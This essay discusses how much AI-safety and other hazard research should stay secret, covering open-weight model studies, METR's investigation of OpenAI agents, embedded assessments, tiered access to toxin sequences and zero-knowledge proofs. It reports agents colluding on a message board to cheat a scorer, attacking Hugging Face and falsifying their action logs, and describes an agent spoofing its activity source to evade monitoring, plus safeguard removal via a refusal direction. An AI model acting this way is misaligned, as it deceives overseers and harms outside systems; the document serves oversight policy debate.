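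Most of the gain would come from the outsiders' different assumptions. If the staff couldn't see half of all flaws, the outsiders would raise the combined chance from 39% to 78%. They would also need the right kind of access, since someone who can only send requests to a model can catch it behaving badly but usually can't look inside it to find out why.

If each of ten thousand researchers had only a 0.1% chance of passing on what they saw, the chance that none of them would is about one in 22,000. A company that adopted the proposal would therefore have to assume that its rivals would learn everything the researchers saw. Kokotajlo's plan allows for this by keeping the weights secure and monitoring how outsiders use the model. The public would know what the systems could do, scientists could study them and criticize the company's safety arguments, and terrorists would still not have the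 weights.

That compromise covers less capable misusers, whom the asymmetry argument can leave out. It still depends on filters that can detect a dangerous request among millions of harmless ones. Kokotajlo acknowledges that bad actors would learn some things sooner, and says he is less confident in his particular proposals than in the case against secrecy.

### What outsiders found in open-weight models

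Some companies publish their models' weights, and researchers have found faults in these models that the companies had missed or not disclosed. In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike downloaded DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and asked it to write software. With an ordinary request, about 19% of the programs had serious security flaws. When the researchers said the software was for an industrial system in Tibet, the figure rose to about 27%. Because they ran the weights themselves, they knew the problem was in the model and not in a filter on DeepSeek's website.

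Inspecting open-weight models can also reveal weaknesses in closed ones. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues found ways around the safeguards of open-weight models that also worked, less reliably, on closed models such as ChatGPT. The companies running the closed models could change their defences once they heard about the problem, but nobody could update every downloaded copy of the open ones.

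The same research can help attackers. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues found that in each of 13 open-weight chat models, one simple internal feature largely controlled whether the model refused harmful requests. The finding showed developers how shallow their safeguards were, but it also showed other people that they could switch those safeguards off.

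Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites research in which further training on harmless data made models less safe. It adds that a flaw in one popular open-weight model can spread to many products built on it, and that a fix works only if the makers of those products install it.

Defenders also benefit from open weights. Fortune reported in July 2026 that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, turned to Chinese open-source AI to fight off an attack by OpenAI's agents because the guardrails on American models hindered its defense. Safeguards that don't distinguish defenders from attackers may do some harm even when they work as intended.

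A developer can't recall published weights after finding that a model is more dangerous than it seemed, so the benefit of inspection has to be weighed against a permanent risk. But researchers don't necessarily need the newest weights. Zou, Arditi and their colleagues learned a great deal from models much less capable than the best of their time, whereas people who want to misuse a model usually gain most from the most capable one available. This is a good argument for keeping frontier weights closed for a while and letting researchers study older ones, but it is less persuasive if the most dangerous behaviour, such as hiding reasoning from monitors, appears only in the strongest models.

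A developer could also give selected researchers access to the weights on its own computers before deciding whether to publish them, so that it does not rely only on its own tests to estimate the marginal risk.

### Taking the knowledge out of the model

A developer can also publish the weights but try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by removing dangerous material from the training data. Researchers would lose very little, since they could still examine the whole model. How much misuse this would prevent depends on the subject.

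Suppose a company's previous model scored 30% on a hacking test, and its new model scores 80% instead of 90% because the company removed material about cyberattacks. The removal prevented only a sixth of the improvement. The remaining skill might come largely from general programming ability, which a developer can't remove without ruining the product.

Removal may work better for knowledge that a model can't easily infer from other things it has learned. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered material related to biological threats out of the training data for fairly small models. The filtering had little effect on performance in other subjects, and the models resisted substantial attempts to teach them the missing material afterwards. But they could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the request. Filtering is therefore more effective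 against a misuser who needs the model to supply the facts than against one who already has a textbook and needs help understanding it.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let a few outsiders examine evidence about models that the public couldn't use. During a cybersecurity test in July, a large group of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

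Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack. The most common goal stated in their written reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. They had already found a way to get the answers, but mistakenly believed the scorer would fail them if it detected their method.

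Because the agents were trying to deceive the scorer, OpenAI had to ask why its training had produced agents that would go so far for a score, as well as protect the answers better. Better protection alone might have been enough if the agents had mainly wanted the answers. The investigators also found that many agents had tried to falsify the records of their own actions, though the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

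In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra gives three reasons for publishing such evidence. Companies can learn from one another's failures, which they find legally and socially awkward to discuss in private. Scientists with less to gain from rapid progress can join the debate about safety standards. Readers can also judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to hire friendly ones. Cotra thinks a careful reader of the Hugging Face report can interpret the evidence about as well as its writers can.

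OpenAI decided what the investigators could examine. According to Greenblatt, the agreement covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the attack, mostly between 7 and 13 July. It left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach and the planned remedies. Yet agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

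The investigators also could not query the model responsible for about 95% of the activity. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and said its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible way to prevent another attack, but it ruled out experiments that might have shown whether the model would do the same thing under other conditions.

Commenters on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* disputed how independent the work was. One pointed out that OpenAI could redact the report and refuse to invite METR back. Another replied that OpenAI had twice let the investigators return when the first data proved inadequate. According to the report's opening, which beSpacific (2026) reposted, the investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in all, and OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where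 they noted it.

METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of computing at OpenAI's expense. Because they had little time and many transcripts, the investigators relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although that model had played a small part in the attack. In at least one case, the AI analysis made a malicious act sound more innocent than it was. Chan called the AI tools used to review the records "super, super unreliable".

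METR was therefore partly independent. OpenAI didn't control the careers of METR's staff, but it did control the evidence and whether METR could visit again. The public still probably learned much more about the agents' motives than it would have from OpenAI alone, but the difference is hard to measure because OpenAI's own report drew on METR's work. About a month before METR published its report, it had called for independent researchers to conduct or at least review investigations of serious incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

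### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Outside investigators also depend on employees who will talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides of the dispute.

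The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. The researchers feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals would discourage other staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

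Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can share something improperly while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce a reasonable rule more strictly against people who embarrass it. Outsiders can't tell whether the breach was serious because OpenAI did not say publicly what information the three had mishandled, though doing so might have revealed the information it wanted to protect.

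Even if the dismissals were fair, they may reduce scrutiny. An engineer who isn't sure what the rules allow will probably say less to the next evaluator. OpenAI could limit this by stating in advance what employees may tell an outside investigator, and by letting someone outside the company hear disputes over what they may say.

### Testing what a model knows about nuclear weapons

The Atomic Energy Act hinders each stage of an outside evaluator's test of what an AI model knows about nuclear weapons, even if the company permits the test. Under the Act, information about weapon design can be Restricted Data no matter who produces it. Writing questions about the sensitive parts of a design may require secret knowledge. Someone then has to mark the answers, but a person with a clearance may not tell someone without one which answers are right. A detailed report of the results could reveal the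 same facts.

If a physicist without a clearance built a test from public sources, it would mostly show whether the model can repeat what anyone can look up. It would be more worrying if the model could fill the gaps between those sources, as the three young physicists did in the Nth Country Experiment. The law made their design secret, and it might do the same to a design produced by an AI model. No court seems to have decided whether an AI model's answer can be Restricted Data. Officials would have some discretion, but a cautious company might still avoid tests that could raise the question.

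Anthropic has left the testing of its models for nuclear risks to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains American nuclear weapons. In its 2025 safety report for Claude Opus 4, the company said that it did not run such tests itself and did not publish the NNSA's results. That August it announced a filter, developed with the agency, meant to separate dangerous conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. In early tests the filter was right about 96% of the time.

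The NNSA has the knowledge to do this well, and it doesn't depend on Anthropic for its budget. But nobody outside can check whether its questions were hard enough, or whether one model contains more hazardous knowledge than the last. The 96% figure measures how well the filter sorts conversations, not how much Claude could help someone who got past it.

The restriction is still better justified here than for most AI tests, because a set of hard questions with correct answers would be close to a guide to weapon design. The agency could avoid that danger and still reveal which models it had tested, with or without safeguards, and whether each gave more help than a library would. Legislators would then at least know when that answer had changed.

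## Review without publication

The NNSA's experts can test Claude's knowledge of nuclear weapons without publishing their questions or its answers. The thirty cleared reviewers in the chemical company example worked similarly, and in theory their review had better results than either publication or full secrecy. In practice, somebody has to choose the reviewers and decide what they may see and what they may tell others.

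### Tiered access to protein designs

Companies that make DNA to order screen each order for dangerous genes, mostly by looking for sequences that resemble known threats. *The Paraphrase Project* explains that these methods were not necessarily designed to detect engineered sequences. AI design tools can now rewrite a protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar but it may still work.

Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues tested whether rewritten toxins would get past the screening by sending AI-generated sequences to four developers of screening software. Thousands got through, according to Microsoft's page for their *Science* paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025). AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) reports hundreds, perhaps because it counts only the potentially dangerous ones. After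 the developers patched their software, each version missed just a few percent. The team did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic.

Microsoft describes this as a "cybersecurity-style response", and the team did tell the people who could repair the flaw before it told the public. It still had to decide how much to publish. A full list of the sequences would have helped anyone ordering them from a company that had not yet updated its software. But withholding everything would have prevented other scientists from checking the result or testing new software against the same sequences.

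Wittmann's team chose *tiered access*, releasing different levels of detail to different vetted groups. Anyone can read the paper, but the more sensitive data, including the sequences for potential toxins, are held by the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which AIChE describes as a neutral third party. Researchers who want the data tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and how they plan to use it. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement on how they will use the material. The team had arranged for IBBIS to host the data by the time the paper came out. American officials had wanted a similar channel for the bird flu papers but could find nobody to run it.

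The arrangement lets specialists repeat the work, and the authors don't choose which of their critics see the data. But IBBIS does not seem to have published how many people have applied, how many it has refused, or why. A student at a little-known university may find it hard to prove an honest purpose, and outsiders can't tell how often that happens. IBBIS could publish a yearly count of requests and refusals without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

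The team used design software that anyone can download, so a skilled biologist could probably generate similar sequences without asking IBBIS. The restriction mainly hinders people who could order DNA but could not run the software well.

### Assessors inside AI companies

IBBIS can send an approved applicant a file, but an AI company's system for monitoring its own AI agents is harder to send because it changes constantly and works only in combination with the company's other systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes bringing the reviewers to the system instead. In an *embedded assessment*, independent evaluators get much the same access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as an employee has, usually while working in the developer's offices.

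METR ran the first one in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. An agent could change a single setting to make its activity appear to come from a different source, which made the monitoring much less likely to cover it. METR thought this flaw would be very hard to notice without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. It also found a bug that left some agents' helpers unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed in less than 24 hours. An outsider found faults that the staff had missed, and this did not require giving the public a description of the system.

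METR and Redwood Research's investigation at OpenAI that summer was the second such assessment. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to give independent evaluators this kind of access, and Anthropic's has promised to make it permanent.

Having evaluators work on the company's premises makes some leaks less likely. They can use company laptops in a locked room, and the company can log what they open and check what they take away. But they may also overhear conversations about unrelated work, and they will still remember what they learned after they leave. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. The United States already bars some senior bank examiners from paid work for a bank they supervised until a year has passed. An evaluator under such a rule might be less of a risk than the company's own engineers, who may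 be free to join a rival straight away.

What the public gains depends on what the evaluators may publish. Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels:

| Published | What outsiders learn | Value to the public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Not even that a review took place | None directly, though the company may repair what the evaluators found |
| A statement that the review occurred | The company, the purpose and the dates | Very little, and readers may mistake the statement for a pass |
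| A summary report | The scope, main findings, limits on access and recommendations | Readers learn the conclusions but have to take them on trust |
| A detailed report | Also the methods, evidence, reasoning and open questions | Other experts can judge whether the evidence supports the conclusions |

They recommend a detailed report at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive information but not findings that are merely embarrassing, and the evaluators would say whether the cuts affected their conclusions. Current practice falls short of this. OpenAI's agreement with its investigators let OpenAI remove any nonpublic information beyond an agreed description of the work. A broader METR report, which drew on the Anthropic assessment, left out some supporting context without marking each omission.

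Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let a company block the findings but not the announcement that a review took place. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to take part. Suppose companies host 100 reviews, of which 30 find something serious. They block 24 of those reports, along with 6 of the 70 that found nothing serious. Of the 70 reports the public can read, 64 (91%) are reassuring, although only 70% of all the reviews found nothing serious. But a reader who sees an announcement with no report can infer an 80% chance (24 out of 30) that the evaluators found something serious. Companies that use an exit clause should therefore at least have to announce every review. Charnock and colleagues would prefer that companies could not block findings at all.

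### Committees that decide what to withhold

Under both arrangements, someone must judge which details are too dangerous to publish. If the researchers or their employer decide alone, they can label an embarrassing result hazardous. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes that a committee rule on each restriction in AI safety research. The committee could redact part of the work, share it only with vetted outsiders, or delay its release.

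The committee would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and at least one outside expert in the subject. A company could replace the outside expert with its own safety team where the knowledge is proprietary, but claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk would still need a named external reviewer. Research used to justify releasing an AI system would go to a standing committee that keeps minutes, like the boards that approve medical experiments. Before restricting anything, members would complete and sign a form with five parts:

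1. who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
2. how plausible the misuse is and how much harm it would do
3. whether redaction, aggregation or controlled access could reduce the danger
4. which level of disclosure the committee has chosen
5. a date or condition for reconsidering the decision.

A public log would show the kinds of material withheld, the level of disclosure, the review date and the committee members' names. Anyone could appeal on the grounds that the restriction was too broad, that the committee was not independent enough, or that the review date had passed. A new committee would hear the appeal, and at least half its members must have had no part in the original decision.

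The review date may be the most useful part, because it forces someone to reconsider the secrecy. But the form has a serious gap, since all five parts concern misuse or the restriction itself, and none covers who could have checked the withheld material or what they might have found. Adding a question about this would make members compare the risk of misuse with the loss of scrutiny before they signed.

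Nobody has tried the procedure. Navaie calls the wider code it belongs to a well-specified proposal, not a validated intervention, and admits that a rich organization could produce convincing paperwork with little substance. A laboratory that adopted the code alone would also take on burdens that its competitors avoided, so Navaie wants journals and funders to require it. Some evidence suggests that the field needs more outside checking. In a pilot survey of ten AI alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside attempt to break its main claim. Only one person coded the papers, and the sample is so small that the true share could be as high as 28%.

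### Proof without disclosure

Committees, embedded evaluators and vetted applicants all have to see at least some of the secret. A *zero-knowledge proof* avoids this by letting one party convince another that a claim is true without revealing anything else. The 2012 conference paper *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, explains the idea with marbles.

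Alice has two bags and wants to convince Bob that they hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. For each of ten pairs of buckets, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair, and Bob counts the marbles in both. If the totals are equal, the bags held the same number. Bob can't work out what that number was, because he doesn't know how many marbles were in the buckets to begin with. If Alice had rigged one pair to hide a difference, there would be only a one-in-ten chance that Bob left that pair until last. After two rounds, her chance of getting away with it falls to one in a hundred.

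Arms inspectors face a similar problem. Past treaties between the United States and Russia let them count missiles and bombers, but a treaty covering warheads in storage would require them to tell a real warhead from a fake. A picture of the inside would show whether a warhead was real, but it would also reveal the design. Engineers had proposed machines that measure the warhead and show only a green or red light, but the inspectors would worry that the host had rigged the machine, and the host would worry that the inspectors had bugged it.

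Glaser and colleagues proposed comparing each warhead with one that the inspectors believe is genuine. A beam of neutrons passes through the warhead to detectors on the far side. In the version researchers later tested, the host first loads the detectors with the reverse of the expected picture, so a detector that should receive few neutrons starts with a high count. A genuine warhead brings every detector to the same total, apart from random noise, so the inspectors see a blank image, whereas a fake leaves a pattern. The inspectors decide at random which set of loaded detectors goes with which warhead, so the host can't reliably match a doctored set to a fake. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (*Nature*, 2014) reported calculations in which the method detected the removal of material without revealing any information about the design.

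In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested such a system on patterns of aluminium and steel cubes. They could confirm that identical patterns matched and detect significant differences. They also calculated how often a host could cheat successfully. Suppose the host presents nine fakes alongside the genuine reference, with detectors doctored to match the fakes, and the test misses a mismatch 10% of the time. The inspectors have a one-in-ten chance of pairing everything as the host hoped. Otherwise there is a mismatch, which they miss 10% of the time. The host therefore goes undetected with a probability of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%. A second independent round would reduce that to about 4%.

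The method needs a genuine warhead for comparison, which inspectors might choose from a deployed missile. It protects the design only if the host follows the rules. A fake produces a picture that may reveal something, which gives the host a reason not to cheat. No treaty yet requires such inspections, and APS's *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* quotes Goldston describing the work as "Wait and Hurry Up".

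A match does not show that a warhead is safe. If every W69 could spread plutonium in a fire, a perfect inspection would show only that the warheads matched. Zero-knowledge proofs suit claims that both sides can state exactly in advance, but a safety reviewer's most valuable finding is often something nobody had thought to ask about.

### Google's hidden circuits

Google used a zero-knowledge proof for a real hazard in March 2026. Bitcoin and many other systems rely on elliptic-curve cryptography, in which a user publishes one key and keeps a matching one secret. An ordinary computer would take impossibly long to work out the secret key, but a large enough quantum computer could. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) reported a method that they estimated would let a machine with fewer than half a million physical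 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, break a key in about nine minutes. Earlier estimates had required nearly twenty times as many qubits.

Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* presents its proof as a way for others to verify claims about a quantum attack without seeing the attack's details. The researchers wanted people to know their estimate of the resources an attack would need, because anyone who overestimated those resources might put off switching to safer cryptography. But they thought that publishing the circuits, the detailed sequences of quantum operations, might help attackers. They also worried that an unsupported estimate could cause needless panic among cryptocurrency owners.

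Google wrote a program that tests a secret circuit on 9,024 random inputs and counts its operations. To pass, the circuit has to perform the main step of the attack correctly every time. Proof software then produced a short certificate showing that Google had run this program on a circuit that passed and was within the stated size. The program generates the test inputs from the circuit itself, which makes it hard for Google to choose easy ones. A circuit that failed on one input in a thousand would pass only about once in 8,000 attempts.

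In April the security company Trail of Bits produced a false certificate that passed Google's check. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that bugs in the checking program let a circuit perform its most demanding operations without adding to the count. The false certificate was for a circuit that supposedly used none of these operations, and nobody could have told from the certificate that the breakthrough wasn't real. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims were unaffected. Trail of Bits found the bugs only because Google had published the program with good instructions. People who accept such a proof have to trust the software instead of the scientists' word, but outsiders can inspect the software without seeing the secret.

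The secret lasted 63 days, according to *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026). André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, published circuits of similar size in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). One used about 1.9 million of the expensive operations for the main step, compared with Google's 2.1 million, but needed slightly more qubits. Craig Gidney, who had designed Google's circuits, congratulated him. Gidney admits in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that the team had already published the key technique in a paper on another subject, and that anyone could have made the connection.

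Gidney gives three reasons to expect the same result elsewhere. Announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem, and in this case it led to an open competition, described in *ECDSA.Fail* (2026), to shrink the same kind of circuit. Knowing that a solution exists can make it much easier to find. Criminals and spies also learn from the announcement whom to threaten for the details. Gidney, who had helped write the March paper, concluded, "We should just publish openly."

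Nobody had a quantum computer that could run the circuits during those 63 days, so the secrecy probably prevented no thefts. It also did little harm, since defenders had the estimate they needed. The case still shows why a zero-knowledge proof, which hides everything except the claim, may protect a warhead better than it protected this attack. Learning that two warheads match does not help anyone build one. But in Bostrom's terms, Google withheld the data and released the idea, because a competent researcher who learns that an attack needs only 1,200 error-corrected qubits knows what to look for.

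### Leaks, selection and silence

Anyone who sees a secret may pass it on, including any of the chemical company's thirty reviewers. How much a leak matters depends partly on whether anyone can repair the damage. A leaked description of Anthropic's monitoring bug would have been of little use a day later, but a toxin sequence could stay useful to an attacker for years. Holders can therefore accept the risk of admitting many more reviewers when looking for faults they can fix quickly.

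The host's power over its reviewers is harder to deal with. A company that invites evaluators only when it expects good results will end up with a misleadingly favorable set of reports, and evaluators who hope to be invited back have a reason to soften bad ones. An Illinois law requires large AI developers to have an outside auditor check each year that they comply with its rules, but the developers still hire the auditors.

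Organizations in older industries have less choice over who reviews them. The American nuclear regulator stations at least two of its own inspectors at every power plant. A slaughterhouse can't legally operate without a federal meat inspector present, so it can't dismiss the inspector and keep working. A committee of Congress, not the weapons laboratories, chose the Drell Panel. If a regulator chose the evaluators for AI companies and paid them from a levy on the industry, no company could dismiss an evaluator for criticizing it. The regulator might choose badly, though, and few organizations can currently do the work.

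Reviewers who have agreed to confidentiality may also be unable to warn the people in danger. METR's public report on its work at Anthropic does not describe what would have happened if the company had refused to fix the flaws. Charnock and colleagues suggest taking serious concerns to a senior safety official at the company, then to its board and, in exceptional cases, to the government. They also want agreements to preserve evaluators' rights as whistleblowers.

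Telling the government may not be enough, since warnings about the SRAM-A missiles were ignored for sixteen years. Evaluators therefore need some right to speak publicly, even if only to say that a serious fault remains unrepaired. This could prompt attackers to start searching, as Google's announcement did with researchers, so evaluators should speak only after the company has had time to act.

Software researchers often give a company a fixed period to repair a flaw before publishing it, and embedded evaluators could agree on a similar deadline before starting work. A deadline would suit a monitoring bug that engineers can fix in a day. It would be much harder to apply to a flaw like the one Google found, because replacing the cryptography behind a currency may take years and the danger grows as quantum computers improve.
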